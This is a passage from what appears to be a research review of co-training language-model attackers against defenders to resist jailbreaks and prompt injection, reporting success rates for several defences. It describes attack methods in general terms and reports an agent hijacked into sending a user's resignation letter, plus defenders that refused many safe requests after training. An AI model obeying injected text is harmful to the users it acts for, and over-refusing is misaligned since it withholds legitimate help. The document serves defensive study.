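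PAIR was also the attack method CHASE handled worst, perhaps because PAIR revises its prompts after each refusal. After three rounds, the defender still answered more than half of PAIR's attacks, though often with less useful content than before.

The training also made the defender less helpful. After one round, it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it complied with only 44 per cent of 250 safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and with only 8 per cent of harmless questions about games and fiction. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10.

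In OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, the largest experiment of this kind, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker using about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. GPT-Red can change one piece of outside material that the defending agent reads, such as a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, it beat an older OpenAI model more often than the human competitors had.

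OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. It trained the model on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some whole categories of task. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over half to 89 per cent of the attacks, depending on the test. Marking errors explain some of the recorded failures, but strong attacks of a familiar kind evidently still succeeded fairly often. None of the attacks people had written for the 2025 competition worked.

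GPT-Red also attacked GPT-5.6 directly on the competition scenarios and succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. It could adjust to the model's replies, but it wasn't new to GPT-5.6, which had already trained on its attacks. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

**A fresh attacker**

Yang and colleagues tested CODEL against two collections of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The attacks succeeded 8 and 12 per cent of the time, two to three times the rate on AgentDojo. These rates were lower than for any rival defence they tested, but that may be due as much to weak attacks as to CODEL's strength. The same attacks beat the best rival, Meta-SecAlign, only 19 and 17 per cent of the time, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues beat a defence of the same name 96 per cent of the time. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but a stronger search would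 probably do better against CODEL too.

Two earlier co-trained defences, Lifelong Safety Alignment and a similar project called MAGIC, did far worse. Qi and colleagues tested the defenders released by both projects against their own attacker, which keeps a growing library of strategies and uses the defender's responses to choose which to try next. It succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time against each defender. In the main experiments, with up to 60 tries per request, it succeeded 94 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 78 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

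Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full test of their defence. Their attacker succeeded 41 per cent of the time against an untrained agent and 26 per cent after co-training. They then ran the co-trained attackers against two stronger models and fine-tuned their agent on the cases in which those models completed the task safely. This cut the attackers' success rate to 0.2 per cent. When they froze the agent and kept training the attacker against it, the rate never rose above 0.6 per cent.

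That attacker shared the agent's underlying model and began from a co-trained version, so it may have shared its blind spots. GPT-5.4, an unrelated attacker, did much better. On a separate set of tasks called AgentLAB, the attacks it adapted to the agent succeeded 37 per cent of the time before training, 16 per cent after co-training and 14 per cent after the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had cut the related attacker's success more than a hundredfold, but it barely reduced GPT-5.4's.

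| Defence | Attacker it trained with | Unseen attacks | Attacker that adapts to the finished defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE, after three rounds | Gets answers more often than at the start, but less useful ones | Average score down 76% | PAIR still gets an answer more than half the time |
| CODEL | 3% | 4% on AgentDojo | 8% and 12% |
| CoER | 0.2% | 2% on AgentDojo | 0.6% for a related attacker, 14% for GPT-5.4 |
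| GPT-5.6 | Below 4% | From 11% to nearly half for the strongest attacks held back; none of the human ones | |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment and MAGIC | | | Over 92% |

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Two studies from November 2026 show that a training attacker may keep repeating the same kinds of attack, although it is most useful if it keeps finding different ones.

In the first, Tava measured how different the attacks on each request were from one another. A language-processing model turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that similar texts end up close together. If d_b is the average distance between attacks on request b, the measure is

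diversity retained = Σ d_b after training / Σ d_b before training.

After 12 rounds, three separate runs had retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attacks had also got longer, which makes them look more alike on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length shows a smaller loss, with 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 retained. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which probably makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

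The attackers became much more effective as their range of attacks narrowed. At the start, their first attempt at a request almost never beat the untrained defender, but by the end it did so 58 to 85 per cent of the time. Some attackers narrowed more than others. Of seven broad families of attack, a single family accounted for 79 per cent of one attacker's successes by the end, while another attacker spread nearly all of its successes over four.

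A learning defender doesn't seem to cause the attacker's loss of diversity, even though each patch removes some of the attacks that used to work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared an attacker facing a learning defender with one facing a defender that never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the fixed defender had retained 0.50 of its diversity, compared with 0.89 for the other. After 24 updates, the figures were 0.52 and 0.55. A learning defender may delay the loss, but even that is uncertain, because there was only one run of each kind and the two had already diverged before the first defender update.

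The more likely cause is the attacker's reward, which depends only on success. In every batch, the successful attacks were more alike than the batch as a whole, and training made the attacker write more attacks like them. An attack that resembled an earlier success was then 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a failure, so the next batch was even less varied. By the end of the co-trained run, more than 80 per cent of attacks began with the same four words.

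Even so, the defender didn't learn to stop them. In the later rounds, each update moved it towards the right answer on all of the last 20 training examples, but the attacker still beat it about 60 per cent of the time. Each defender update was very short, and longer training might have worked better.

Wallace and colleagues had the same problem when they trained an attacker against a single defender, so they used many defenders instead. An attack that beats one model may fail against another, so the attacker has to probe each for its own weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them. Zhang and colleagues also bring back older versions of both sides, so that neither loses the ability to handle earlier opponents. This should help against the cycling seen in other repeated games, but the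 attacker's success rate after co-training was only slightly lower with the older versions (26 per cent) than without them (28 per cent).

### Convergence or a weak attacker?

Markasserithodi and colleagues take the shrinking gains from round to round as a sign that the contest is converging. If the two sides had reached an equilibrium, a capable attacker with time to adapt couldn't improve against the finished defence.

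Shrinking gains don't show that a defence will hold up. CODEL's success rate levelled off in the same way when its attacker was a fixed list that couldn't learn. An attacker that learns can also stall, either because nearly all its attempts fail and give it almost no useful feedback, or because it has narrowed to a few kinds of attack that the defender now recognises. In all these cases the success rate falls towards zero even if the defence still has other weaknesses.

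The results for CHASE's own attacker don't fit the claim of convergence very well either. The share of its attacks that got an answer rose from 51 to 62 to 76 per cent over the three rounds, but the answers became much less useful, so its average score on the stricter measure fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. On one of the two sets of requests, the score barely changed between the second and third rounds. At that point the defender was still improving against the five published methods but had almost stopped improving against its training attacker.

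There is good evidence that some of these attackers were competent. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender and let only the attacker learn, the attacker's success rate rose from 27 to 66 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' attacker improved from 39 to 66 per cent against an untrained agent. Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of their attacker were better at beating nearly every version of the defender. A defender that holds such attackers to a success rate of a few per cent has learnt something substantial.

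But this shows only that the attackers could beat weak defences. Two other results suggest that the finished defences still have weaknesses the training attackers didn't find.

Attackers were more likely to beat the final agent when they had several attempts. A single attempt by one of Zhang and colleagues' older attackers succeeded in 0.25 per cent of cases. When four attackers shared eight attempts, at least one attempt succeeded in 5 per cent of cases. The other seven attempts must therefore have succeeded almost 0.7 per cent of the time on average, so the choice of attacker mattered as well as the number of attempts. A spammer or fraudster can usually make far more than eight.

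An attacker that learns only by playing against one defender also lacks outside sources of new attacks. Qi and colleagues' attacker collects strategies from public sources as well as inventing its own, and without those sources its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78 to 52 per cent. The filter they trained against this attacker improved greatly as the attacker's library grew from 50 to 200 strategies, but families of attack that the filter had never seen still succeeded 26 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

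The falling success rates are mostly evidence that the defences got better at resisting the attackers they trained with and similar ones. To show broader robustness, a developer would have to train several unrelated attackers from scratch against the finished defence, reward them for finding varied attacks, and report how their success grows with the number of attempts.

### What developers do in practice

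Anthropic has relied more on people to play the fresh attacker. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes rules about what is and isn't allowed, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the filters on them. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, where a single approach gets a model to answer most forbidden questions.

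In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. But the version they tested refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A revised version cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent. When Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

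*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a successor that assesses each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A filter that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. The system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Human testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute published its automated attack on deployed classifiers a month later.

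These filters probably held up better than most of the defences above because they only have to block a limited range of dangerous subjects, and a universal jailbreak has to work on many questions. By contrast, a single hidden instruction on any subject can compromise an agent that reads email and web pages.

OpenAI faces that harder problem with the agent in its Atlas browser, and it uses a learning attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair loop:

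1. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an attack and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent.
2. It sees everything the agent did, including private reasoning that outsiders can't see, and revises the attack several times.
3. When it finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent, concentrating on the attacks that the current one fails to resist.
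4. Engineers use the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.
5. Techniques that outsiders use against real users go into the same loop.

In December 2025, this process led to a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. In one of the failures it uncovered, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its forerunners to train every production model since GPT-5.2.

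The loop depends on finding and fixing weaknesses faster than outsiders can exploit them, and retraining a large model takes time. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids retraining. After each successful attack, the system writes a rule about what to look for, and on later tasks it adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions. In tests with one adaptive attacker, 8 per cent of attacks on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded, compared with 35 per cent under the best fixed defence. The advantage was smaller with Kimi K3, which was harder to attack in the first place: 10.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 13.9 per cent.

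OpenAI doesn't expect its loop to eliminate prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people and considers "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. It also advises people to leave the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, and to check purchases and emails before confirming them. These precautions limit what a hijacked agent can do, even if nobody has trained against the attack.
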